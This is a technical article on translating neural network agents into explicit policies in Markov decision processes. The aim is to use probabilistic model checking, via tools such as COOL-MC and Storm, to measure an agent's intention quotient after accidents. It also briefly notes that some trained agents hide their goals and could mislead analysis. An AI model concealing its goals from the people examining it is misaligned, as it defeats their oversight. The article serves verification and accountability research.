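# Translating a neural network agent into an explicit policy in a Markov decision process with few samples

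## Neural agents, Markov decision processes and explicit policies

A neural agent is a program that chooses actions by running a trained neural network on a description of its situation. Translating such an agent into an explicit policy means writing down which action it takes in each state of a mathematical model of its surroundings, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An analyst can then compute how likely the agent was to cause a given outcome, such as a collision, and compare that probability with those under other policies. Translation is difficult because a realistic model can have millions of states, and the usual way to learn what the network does in a state is to run it there.

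*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes an accountability method for judging, after an accident, whether an autonomous agent acted towards causing it. The method takes the agent as a policy in an MDP, so a neural network agent would first have to be translated into one. According to the paper, this would require a "sample-efficient" method that covers at least the states relevant to the case, which it does not provide. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), lists the same gap among the method's limitations, and a footnote explains that the driving agent under test was handcrafted. The experiments therefore did not require the translation.

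### A car approaching a crossing

The test case in both works, a car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a partly slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view, illustrates what an MDP contains. A state is a complete description of the situation, made up of the car's position to the metre, its speed from 0 to 5 m/s, the pedestrian's position, and fixed conditions such as the truck and the slipperiness. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. On dry road, accelerating adds 1 or 2 m/s, braking subtracts 1 or 2, and coasting either keeps the speed or loses 1, with the outcome determined at random. The pedestrian also moves at random in this model, so only the car chooses its actions.

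An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that matters for the future. A trace is a sequence of visited states, such as those in the last seconds before the collision. It is valid if, at every step, at least one action has a nonzero probability of leading to the next state. The event is the set of states whose occurrence is in question, here all the collisions.

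A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. In the simplest case, it is a function π that assigns one action to each state. This policy is memoryless, because only the present state counts, and deterministic, because the same state always yields the same action. A random policy gives each action a probability in each state, and a policy with memory may also depend on the path that led to the state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume the simplest case; agents with memory or random choice take more work to translate. A modeller can sometimes avoid memory by including the remembered information in the state, as the designers of an aircraft collision avoidance system did when they made the previous advisory to the pilot a state variable.

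Fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, called the induced chain, that describes what happens under that policy. If the policy is deterministic, the chain moves from state s to state s′ with probability Pπ(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′). If the policy is random, Pπ(s, s′) is the average of P(s, a, s′) over the actions a, weighted by the probability that the policy takes a in s.

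### Computing with an explicit policy

Probabilistic model checking computes exact probabilities, up to a stated precision, from such a model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a toy model of sepsis treatment small enough to work by hand. In state 0 the doctor has two options. The first leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7; the second leads to death with probability 0.6 and to state 1 with probability 0.4. State 1 has only one option, under which the patient dies with probability 0.2. The probability of death is therefore 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 under a policy that takes the first option and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 under one that takes the second. These are the lowest and highest death probabilities possible under any policy.

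Large models work the same way, with one unknown per state. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching the event from s. It is 1 inside the event and 0 where no path leads to it. For every other state in a Markov chain, x(s) is the sum over all next states s′ of Pπ(s, s′) · x(s′), which gives a system of linear equations. In an MDP, the highest probability satisfies the same equation with a maximum over the actions, and the lowest with a minimum. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration as three standard ways to solve these equations. Most tools use value iteration, which starts from zero outside the event and applies the equations repeatedly. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that round k yields the probability of reaching the event within k steps, so the values approach the true probability from below. According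 to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular checkers had no sound rule for when to stop until about a decade earlier, so they could report a figure that was too low without warning. Newer variants also compute an upper bound.

Storm is a widely used open-source model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes a model, written in Python or in a modelling language such as PRISM or JANI, and a property, such as the highest probability of reaching any state labelled "collision". Storm then computes that probability, for every state if the user wants it, and on request returns a policy that attains it. The default precision is one in a million, and loosening it can change the result noticeably. On a model of a children's board game with about 22,500 states, Storm put the best chance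 of winning at 0.63, but at 0.58 when the precision was loosened to 0.1.

For the car, Cano Córdoba reports that calls to the checker generally took under a second, so the bottleneck is translating the network into an explicit policy. Their intention quotient places the agent between the best and the worst policy for bringing about a collision, which requires three probabilities: the highest, the lowest and the agent's own. An analyst can compute the highest and the lowest from the MDP and the set of policies allowed for comparison, without examining the network, and needs the translation only for the agent's own probability.

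### How a network holds a policy

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The formula contains no list of states. It takes the state variables as input and, in a typical agent, outputs one score per action. The agent takes the action with the best score.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) compares a policy stored as a table with a neural network trained to replace it. The table covered a grid of 120 million points over seven state variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, its angle and both speeds, and gave a score for each of five possible advisories at every point. It took up more than 2 GB, even after being thinned out by a factor of 180, while the network took up 2.4 MB. Translating the network into an explicit policy means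 going in the opposite direction. The original table cannot be used as that policy because the network does not match it exactly. Even with a training objective designed to preserve the table's advisories, the network reproduced only 90 to 94 percent of those that told the pilot to turn.

Tables grow so fast because the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. In the car model, the stated ranges allow 61 × 11 positions for the car, 6 speeds and 61 × 16 positions for the pedestrian, or about 3.9 million combinations. The finished MDP has only about 120,000 states, probably because most combinations cannot arise from the starting situation. A second pedestrian with the same range of positions would multiply the 3.9 million by 976, to about 3.8 billion. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this exponential growth the "state explosion problem". Continuous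 variables, such as real speeds and distances, add to the problem because the modeller must first decide how finely to divide them into steps.

### Three things called samples

"Few samples" can mean three different things, and the literature does not keep them apart.

A query gives the network one state and records the action it returns. The analyst picks the state, and the environment is not involved. In *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024), sampling a policy means querying it. The state must be in a form that the network accepts. In Gross's full sepsis study, the model identifies each state by an integer, but the network takes 47 clinical measurements as input, so each query includes a conversion. For a car that drives by camera, the conversion is a serious problem of its own because someone has to produce an image for each state, and many different images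 fit the same state.

In a simulated step, the agent runs in its environment or in a simulator. The network returns an action for the current state, and the next state is then drawn at random. When reinforcement learning researchers call a training method sample-efficient, they usually mean that it needs few such steps. The analyst does not choose which states the agent visits, so the samples include few rare states. But the analyst can use many simulated runs to estimate how often the agent reaches the event, without writing out a policy. This is called statistical model checking, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention as a less demanding but less precise alternative.

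When an investigator cannot access the agent, for instance because the manufacturer refuses or because the "agent" was a human, only recorded traces are available. These cover only what happened and may not even include the actions. For example, if the log records that the car lost 1 m/s on a dry road, the driver may have braked or coasted, since both can have that effect.

An analyst's access determines which of these they can get. An analyst who holds the network, or can send it states and receive actions, can make queries. If they also have the MDP or a simulator, they can run simulated steps and so generate any number of new traces. If a company only lets investigators watch its agent in the company's own simulator, they get simulated steps but can't freely choose states unless the simulator can start from any state. An analyst with only logs can neither make queries nor run new steps.

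### Why few queries need an assumption

Suppose an investigator has queried the car's network in all but one of the 120,000 states. Two networks could give the same answers in all the queried states, but in the remaining state one could brake and the other accelerate. Any method that uses only the answers must produce the same table for both networks, so the table is wrong for at least one of them. After only 1,000 queries, the answers are compatible with 3 to the power of 119,000 different policies.

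Picking the queries at random reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a proposed table matches the network in 300 randomly drawn states, the investigator can be about 95 percent confident that the two differ in fewer than 1 percent of all states. But 1 percent of the car model is 1,200 states, and the collision may depend on only a few of them. Working from the network's weights isn't easy either. Some methods analyse a network's formula over whole regions of inputs at once, but Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) point out in *COOL-MC* that one of these methods limits the kinds of network it can handle.

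So every method that saves queries assumes something, and three assumptions recur.

The agent never reaches some states. A car that always slows down early never gets to the crosswalk at full speed, so what its network would do in that state has no effect on the induced chain. The share of unreachable states varies by task. Gross and colleagues found that a trained taxi agent could reach only 252 of the 8,576 states in its MDP, but in a task with two moving obstacles to avoid, the same procedure still left 1,000,000 of 1,077,628 states.

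Some choices do not affect the outcome. When the car is a metre from the pedestrian on a wet road, braking and coasting may lead to a collision with the same probability. In the toy sepsis model, a single query in state 0 is enough to determine the death probability. Pranger and colleagues use this idea to compute bounds. They leave the choice open in every state they have not queried and calculate the best and worst outcomes that could follow. If even the worst case is safe enough, no further queries are needed.

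A neural network agent presumably chooses similar actions in similar states. If it brakes at 3 m/s and at 5 m/s, for example, it presumably also brakes at 4 m/s. Pranger and colleagues use this assumption in an optional step that groups similar states and tests only a fraction of each group, and they concede that this can miss unsafe behaviour. Any simpler policy fitted to a sample of the network's choices relies on the same assumption.

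Similarity is the weakest of the three. An analyst who trusts the MDP can use it and the recorded actions to work out whether the agent can reach a given state and whether the choice there makes a difference. If the agent cannot reach the state, or the choice makes no difference, the missing action does not matter. Similarity gives only a guess about the missing action, and the only direct way to check it is to query the agent, which the guess was meant to avoid.

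Translation methods differ in their assumptions and in the access they require. Gross and colleagues query the network in every state it can reach, which gives the induced Markov chain exactly. Pranger and colleagues query the network in the states where its choice most affects the outcome and put bounds on the rest. Another approach fits a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to a set of the network's choices and analyses the tree instead of the network. If analysts cannot query the agent, they can still try to build a smaller model of its behaviour from recorded traces.

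## Measuring intent from an explicit policy

An analyst may need to write out more or less of a network's policy, depending on what they want to compute from it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues need the policy only to compute how likely the event is when the agent follows it. If that probability is close to the highest that any policy could achieve, they treat this as "evidence of intentional behavior" rather than proof of intent, because an MDP contains no information about the agent's beliefs.

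The method starts from an idealised agent with perfect knowledge of its environment. Such an agent intends an event if, from every state, its policy makes the event as likely as any allowed policy could. Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why few real agents would pass this test: training may end before the policy is optimal, the MDP the agent learned in may differ from the one the analyst uses, and the agent may be balancing several goals. For example, a car programmed both to hit pedestrians and to reach the end of the street will sometimes give up a chance to hit a pedestrian in order to reach the end of the street. The method therefore measures how close the agent comes to the ideal.

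### Agency and the intention quotient

For a state s, the analyst computes three probabilities of reaching the event. Write pmax(s) for the highest that any allowed policy can bring about, pmin(s) for the lowest, and pπ(s) for the probability under the agent's own policy π. Agency is the gap between the extremes:

σ(s) = pmax(s) − pmin(s)

The intention quotient is the agent's position inside that gap:

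ρ(s) = (pπ(s) − pmin(s)) / (pmax(s) − pmin(s))

A quotient of 1 means that no allowed policy would have made the event more likely, and 0 means that none would have made it less likely. If agency is zero, the quotient is undefined because every policy makes the event equally likely. If agency is tiny, a quotient near 1 is weak evidence of intent, because an agent indifferent to the event could easily score that high by chance.

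Both extremes depend on which policies the analyst allows. In the car study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without that restriction, the comparison would include cars that stand still on an empty road, which could lower pmin and so raise the quotient of every car that drives normally. The agent's own policy also has to be in the allowed set, or its quotient could fall below 0 or rise above 1. For a neural agent, the analyst has to check this by observing its actions, since there is no other way to tell whether it ever stops on an empty road.

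Cano Córdoba proves that agency is the same whether the analyst asks about causing the event or avoiding it, and that the quotients for the two questions add up to 1.

### An invented example with two decisions

The following example is not from the literature. A chain of a hundred states leads to a state s0, whatever the agent does. In s0, action a leads to state s1 with probability 0.8 and action b leads there with probability 0.1; otherwise the run ends safely. In s1, the action "hit" causes the event with probability 0.9 and "avoid" causes it with probability 0.1. If the event does not happen, the run ends safely.

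From s0, the highest probability of the event is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the lowest is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so agency is 0.71. In s1, agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. There are four possible policies:

| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Probability of the event from s0 | Quotient in s0 | Quotient in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | hit | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| a | avoid | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| b | hit | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1 |
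| b | avoid | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the second row takes the more dangerous action in s0, but its quotient there is only 0.10 because it would avoid the event in s1. The quotient in a state therefore depends on the agent's action in that state and on everything it would do afterwards, so an analyst who has queried the network only in s0 cannot compute the quotient for s0.

### Averaging along a trace

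An accident is a sequence of states, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues average over the trace. For a trace τ with n states, its agency is the plain mean of the agency in each state:

σ(τ) = (1/n) · Σ σ(s)

The quotient of the trace is a weighted mean, in which each state counts in proportion to its agency:

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s) · ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

Since σ(s) · ρ(s) equals pπ(s) − pmin(s), the second formula simplifies to the sum of pπ(s) − pmin(s) over the trace, divided by the sum of pmax(s) − pmin(s). States without agency add nothing to either sum, but they still lower the agency of the trace. The final state is always one of them, because the event has already happened there.

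A side effect of the weighting is that the result depends on where the trace starts. In the invented example, suppose the agent that chooses b and "hit" goes through all hundred lead-up states, happens to reach s1 despite choosing b, and causes the event. The three probabilities are the same in each lead-up state as in s0, so the agent's quotient is 0.11 in those 101 states and 1 in s1. The average over the trace is 0.12. If the investigator starts the trace at s0 instead, the average is 0.58, although the agent and the event are the same. The method takes the trace as given, so an investigator would do well to fix its starting point before computing anything.

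In the thesis, Cano Córdoba adds a definition of commitment that depends on the order of the states. An agent is committed to the event if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the event is still possible and not yet practically certain. This would identify an agent that starts to pursue the event late in the trace, which an average can hide. As printed, the definition is too easy to satisfy because that point can be the last state of the trace. If the trace ends in the event, the condition on the quotient no longer applies at that state, so every agent counts as committed on every such trace. Requiring the point to come earlier would fix this. The car study does not use the definition.

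### Thresholds and counterfactual traces

To reach a conclusion from the two averages, the investigator sets a minimum for agency and an upper and a lower threshold for the quotient. If agency reaches its minimum, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient at or below the lower threshold is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, the evidence is insufficient. The car study sets the minimum for agency at 0.5 and the quotient thresholds at 0.75 and 0.25, which Cano Córdoba calls "reasonable arbitrary choices". The thesis recommends that everyone involved agree on the values beforehand and fit them to the standard of proof, which is usually stricter in criminal cases than in civil ones. How to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a quotient remains an open question.

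Evidence is often insufficient because the agent had little control over the outcome of the accident. On a slippery road with a truck in the way, a careful driver and a malicious one may hit the pedestrian about equally often. In such cases, Cano Córdoba and colleagues add counterfactual traces, which resemble the original but change some of the circumstances. They generate a batch, pool it with the original trace and recompute both averages, repeating this until they reach a verdict or a limit on the number of traces.

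They describe three ways to generate such traces. An expert can ask questions such as "What if the car had driven slower?" and translate each one into a trace. A program can vary chosen state variables within set ranges. A program can also use a measure of distance between states to search for traces that stay close to the original at every step. This measure can be derived from the MDP by treating states as close when their transitions are similar, but such distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain to a court.

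The car study varies state variables. The thesis version keeps the recorded positions of the car and pedestrian and the car's speed at every step, and changes only conditions that are constant throughout the scene, such as how slippery the road is. (The 2023 paper calls the variables to be changed "integral" and the others "peripheral"; the thesis swaps the two labels.) The new trace must still be valid, so each step must be possible under some action, and it must still end in the event.

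A counterfactual trace made in this way keeps the car's recorded movements but sets them on a dry road. At each point, the method compares how the agent would continue with how the best and worst policies would. Because the trace doesn't simulate what the agent itself would have done on a dry road, it may include states the agent would never have reached. A translation that covers only the states the agent visits in its own runs can therefore miss some that the method needs.

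### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on the collision at the crosswalk, in an MDP with about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. They wrote the trace and the agent by hand. They programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it could, so they knew what the verdict should be.

Both works' formula counts a collision whenever the pedestrian is within 5 metres of the car along the road *or* across it. The "or" should probably be "and", because the formula as written would count a pedestrian standing 50 metres ahead in the same lane as a collision.

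On the original trace, the car's quotient was 0.73, just below the threshold of 0.75, and its agency was 0.18, far below its threshold of 0.5, so there was no verdict. The car was close to the worst possible driver, but the best possible driver would not have done much better.

The counterfactual traces varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, whether the truck blocked the view, and how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car. Values were drawn at random from set ranges, in batches of five traces, and the results were averaged over five repetitions. The quotient rose from 0.78 with 6 traces in all to 0.81 with 11, 0.83 with 16 and 0.84 with 21. Agency rose from 0.33 to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.50 over the same steps. The results with 21 traces were enough to judge the behaviour intentional, after a little over five minutes of computing.

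The quotient had passed its threshold after the first batch, and the other fifteen traces served only to raise agency to 0.5. If the investigators had required 0.55, the loop would have continued. Agency depends on the MDP and the allowed policies but not on the agent, so the extra traces were needed because of the circumstances of the accident, not because the car's behaviour was ambiguous. An investigator studying a neural agent can therefore compute the agency of any number of candidate traces without querying the network, then query it only on those where agency is high. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention that the selection can favour such traces, though they do not connect this to the number of queries.

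They also compared the car with two others in the same scene, one with a reckless driver that ignores the pedestrian and one with a cautious driver.

| Agent | Traces used | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

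The three cars were hard to tell apart on the original trace. One counterfactual trace with high agency was enough to separate them. In that trace, the road was less slippery, the view was clear, and the pedestrian stepped out readily. The reckless car's quotient settled near the middle, which Cano Córdoba interprets as a possible sign of recklessness or negligence.

The ranking matches how the cars were designed. The verdicts do not seem to be an artefact of adding traces until the result crosses a threshold, since the reckless car went through 100 traces without crossing one. But the test covers only one scene with three handwritten agents, and Cano Córdoba concedes that a proper validation would have to compare the quotients with people's judgments of intent. A handwritten policy is also easy to inspect, and its author knows in advance what it does in every state. The study therefore does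 not show how well the method works when the policy first has to be extracted from a network.

### No trained network so far

In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues called for a sample-efficient way to translate a neural network agent into an explicit policy, at least for the relevant states. This was still missing in the thesis two years later. Both works leave agents trained by reinforcement learning to future research.

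They suggest that a translation might come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goal that best explains an agent's recorded behaviour. A policy that pursues this goal could then stand in for the agent. The thesis adds imitation learning, which trains a new agent to copy demonstrations. Both methods would have to be "accurate enough" for an accountability process, but the authors do not quantify this standard. Cano Córdoba also points out that some training methods produce agents that hide their goals, which could mislead inverse reinforcement learning.

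No later study seems to have applied the method to a trained network. The sepsis study by Gross comes close because it contains all three probabilities for a neural agent, although Gross wanted to verify and explain the treatment policy, not measure intent. Over all policies, a patient's highest probability of survival is 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633. Under the network's policy it is 0.8751. Agency at the start of treatment is therefore about 0.24, and the network's quotient for survival is 1.

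The quotient was almost certain to come out as it did, because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy and then continued the training with a filter that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Under the car study's thresholds, the result would still be insufficient evidence, because an agency of 0.24 is below 0.5. The figures do show that the calculation works for a neural agent once the induced Markov chain is available. But this model has only 717 states, all reachable under the network's policy, and Gross could query every one, so the case provides little evidence about whether a few queries would be enough.

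Another group has arrived at a similar comparison from recorded behaviour. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, builds on a measure that equates an agent's intention with its probability of fulfilling a given desire, such as stopping at a stop sign. Montese notes that this probability may be high either because the agent is working towards the outcome or because the outcome is easy to reach. To separate the two, Montese is working on computing the highest value the agent could have attained if it had chosen all its actions to fulfil the desire.

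This corresponds to pmax, but there is no counterpart to pmin. That matters in the sepsis example, where the worst possible treatment policy still achieves 72 percent of the best survival probability (0.633 / 0.8751). Measured against the maximum alone, this policy would look fairly committed to saving patients, but its intention quotient is 0. MacDermott, Belardinelli and colleagues instead define intent in terms of the reasons for which an agent chooses its decision.

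### The states the method needs

The analyst needs pπ(s) for every state s on the original trace and on each counterfactual trace. This probability depends on the agent's action in s and in every state it could reach from s under its own policy, so the method needs the agent's action in all of these states.

Most of these states may not appear in any trace. Two seconds before the collision, the pedestrian could have stepped back instead of forward. Even the most detailed trace of the accident records only what happened after the step forward, but pπ also includes what the car would have done after a step back, for instance whether it would have braked or sped up for another attempt.

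The search for further states can stop where the event has happened or has become impossible. It can also stop wherever agency is zero, because every allowed policy then leads to the event with the same probability, and the analyst already knows that probability from computing pmax and pmin. In the invented example, a trace that runs through the hundred lead-up states to the event requires only two queries, one in s0 and one in s1. The lead-up states need no query because the agent's actions in them make no difference. Their agency of 0.71 comes only from later decisions.

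The choice of event can greatly change the number of states needed to compute its probability. In a study of bridge maintenance, Gross and colleagues trained a network to plan repairs on three bridges over twenty years, in an MDP with 156,579 states. They had to build 27,856 states to compute the probability that some bridge fails, which was 0.0355 (the lowest possible value was 0). They needed only 5,174 states to compute the probability that some bridge falls into poor condition. A bridge passes through poor condition before it fails, so the search for poor condition stops sooner.

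Those counts start from the beginning of the twenty years. An accident investigator starts from the states on the traces, which usually come late in a run, so the search tends to be smaller. Counterfactual traces make it larger because each new set of road conditions gives a new version of the car's MDP. If every version has about 120,000 states, the 21 traces of the car study draw on about 2.5 million states in total. The agent cannot reach all of them, but the study could still need many times as many queries as the original trace alone.

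The number of queries the analyst needs depends on the network's inputs. If slipperiness is not among them, the network takes the same action on a wet road as on a dry one, so one query covers both. The analyst then only has to redo the model checking with new transition probabilities. But if the truck blocks the car's view, removing the truck probably changes the network's inputs, and the analyst must query those states again.

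Agents that do not fit the simplest kind of policy take more work to analyze. If the agent has a memory that can take m different values, Cano Córdoba and colleagues estimate that computing pπ takes m times as much computation as in the memoryless case. If the agent chooses at random with unknown probabilities, the analyst has to query each state enough times to estimate how often the agent takes each action.

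## Querying the network in every state it can reach

An analyst can find every state the agent can reach by starting in its initial state, querying the network, adding the states its action can lead to, and repeating this for each new state until no more appear. This produces the induced Markov chain, from which a model checker can compute the probability of the event without sampling error. The analyst needs no assumption about what the network does in other states, because the agent never reaches them.

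### How COOL-MC builds the chain

Gross and colleagues built this procedure into COOL-MC, an open-source tool that connects trained networks to Storm. COOL-MC takes an MDP written in the PRISM language, a trained network, and the property to compute, such as the probability of a collision. Their 2026 study of platelet stocks at a blood bank gives pseudocode for the procedure, summarized in the following steps.

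1. Begin with the initial state.
2. If the current state is already in the chain, or if the property is already settled there (the collision has happened, for example), go no further from it.
3. Otherwise, add the state to the chain, convert it into the network's input format and query the network for its action.
4. Look up in the MDP every state to which this action leads with a nonzero probability, and copy those transitions into the chain.
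5. Go back to step 2 for each of these successor states.
6. When no states are left, pass the chain to Storm.

The loop must end because the model is finite and each state enters the chain only once, so the number of queries is at most the number of states in the chain. COOL-MC also queries states where the choice of action makes no difference, which a method that queries by importance would skip. In the invented example with a hundred lead-up states, COOL-MC would query all hundred.

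The unreachable states can be left out because they don't affect the agent's behaviour from that starting point. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) calls two policies that induce identical Markov chains "observationally indistinguishable".

A network can give its highest score to an action that the MDP does not allow in that state. COOL-MC then takes the first allowed action in alphabetical order (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). The explicit policy, and therefore the chain, depends on this rule as well as the network. If the real car handles forbidden actions differently, an investigator has to change the rule to match.

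COOL-MC only runs the network forward, so the number of layers and how they are connected affect only the time per query. The platelet network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the bridge maintenance network had four of 512. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies the same construction to policies that run on quantum circuits.

Methods that analyse the network's formula are more restricted, because an exact search for an input that triggers an unsafe action can take time exponential in the size of the network (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). The most mature of these tools also examine only one decision at a time. They might prove that a car never accelerates with a pedestrian a metre ahead, but they do not compute how likely the car is to hit someone over a whole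 run. They do, however, cover continuous regions of inputs, while COOL-MC covers only the states listed in the model.

### How many states it builds

The table compares the size of the full MDP with the number of states that COOL-MC built. The figures come from Gross and colleagues, who used a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and from the 2026 studies of platelet stocks, bridge maintenance and sepsis treatment.

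| Task | States in the MDP | States built | Share built | Build time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet stocks | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 0.3% | not reported |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.9% | 0.3 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 3% | 4.8 |
| Crazy Climber (video game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 14% | 175 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 18% | 51, including checking |
| James Bond (video game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 93% | 1,997 |
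| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 93% | 3,106 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 94% | 3,909 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 95% | 6,619, then checking failed |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 100% | not reported |

The share of states the policy can reach depends largely on how much of the environment the agent controls. A taxi only goes where its driver takes it, so most combinations of position, fuel and passenger never come up. In the collision task, the agent shares a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles. The three objects can take up 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations of positions, which is exactly the number of states built, so the policy ruled out none of them. In the car model, the pedestrian moves at random too, so the car's policy would probably exclude many of the car's own speeds and positions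 but few of the pedestrian's.

Fixing the policy leaves only one action per state, so it removes transitions even where it excludes few states. The number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045 in the sepsis model and from 119 million to 29 million on the 10 × 10 grid. Storm ran out of memory on the full model of that grid but could check the chain in under four minutes. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC took 110 minutes to build a chain that Storm then could not check.

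This saving in memory helps little with computing the intention quotient, which also depends on the highest and lowest probabilities of the event, and these come from the full MDP. On the 10 × 10 grid, the laptop could have computed the agent's probability but not the two values to compare it with. So the method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues only works on models small enough to build in full, and the size of such a model limits the number of queries.

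A small network can answer that many queries in minutes or hours. Dividing the build times in the table by the number of states gives about 2 to 21 milliseconds per state, so querying all 120,000 states of the car model would take between four and 43 minutes. Covering all 21 versions of the model behind the car study's traces, about 2.5 million states, would take between one and 15 hours. Running the network on large batches of states would probably be faster. An investigator can therefore already translate a small network exactly, without a sample-efficient method, if it takes the MDP's own state variables as input.

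Querying every state takes longer when the input is slow to prepare or the agent is slow to run. In the bridge study, Gross repeated one computation while feeding the network a false value for the year within the budget cycle. The chains were at most a few hundred states larger than before, but each run took 30 to 42 minutes instead of about one. Since the network was the same, most of the extra time must have come from the code that altered its inputs. An agent that drives a car using camera images would need an image rendered for every state, which is slower still.

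Once the chain is built, the analyst can use it to answer further questions. Gross and colleagues first computed a probability of 0.029 that the blood bank would run out of platelets within 200 model steps, or about 100 days. In about half of these cases, stocks would fall from five or more units straight to zero, with no period of low stock as a warning. The policy chose one particular order size in 11.8 percent of the reachable states. When they replaced it with a smaller one and rebuilt the chain, the probability of running out barely changed. An investigator could test a car's policy the same way, for instance by replacing every "accelerate" near the crosswalk with "coast".

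These results are exact only for the models. The sepsis model groups about 17,000 patient records into 716 clinical states, and many of the deterioration rates in the bridge model are invented. The tool also needs a finite list of states and actions.

Gross and colleagues offer a partial remedy for cases where the analyst cannot tell exactly what input the network received. The analyst queries the network on every possible value of the uncertain variable and keeps all the actions it returns as possible choices. Storm then computes the lowest and highest probability of the event across those choices. In the taxi task, Gross and colleagues treated fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 as one level in this way. For a camera-driven car, an analyst could do the same with several images of one state, but this would require several queries per state and give a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

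### Agents that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. COOL-MC originally handled such agents by always taking the most likely action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) replaced this with an exact construction that follows every action with a probability above zero and weights each transition by the action's probability. If the agent goes up with probability 0.3 and going up leads to a certain square with probability 0.2, that action contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to that square.

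The shortcut can be completely wrong. For a trained agent in the climbing game Crazy Climber, it gave a collision probability of 0, while the exact construction gave 1. The game model doesn't limit the length of the climb, so presumably even a rare risky action eventually occurs. In a collision avoidance task limited to 100 steps, both gave 0.84.

The exact construction is also much slower. In the climbing game, the number of states rose from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In the avoidance task, the states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 to 1,325 seconds. In all four comparisons, the random agent reached exactly as many states as the full MDP contains. This is expected because such networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability. The agent can then reach every state that any policy can, so following it no longer reduces the number of states.

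In a short accident scene, the analyst can compromise by dropping the least likely actions in each state, with a combined probability of at most q. The chance that the agent takes one of them within T steps is at most q · T, and so is the error in the probability of the event. With q = 0.0001 and a scene of 20 steps, the error is at most 0.002. In the climbing game, T has no limit, so q · T gives no useful bound on the error.

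### Language models as agents

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to agents that are language models. For each query, an encoder turns the state into a prompt describing the task and the current values of the state variables. The model generates an answer, and a parser extracts an action from it or uses a default action if it finds none. The policy used to build the chain depends on the encoder and parser as well as the model, so a different prompt could produce a different policy from the same model.

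They tested five small open models on three tasks from the COOL-MC collection: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a slippery frozen lake without falling into the water, and trading stocks without going bankrupt. The table gives each model's probability of failure on each task, along with that of a network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Taxi runs out of fuel | Falls into the water | Goes bankrupt |
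|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The 0 for Mistral on the lake does not mean that it crossed safely, because its chain has only four states and even the shortest path to the goal passes through seven squares. An agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge of the lake forever would produce the same four states and ten transitions.

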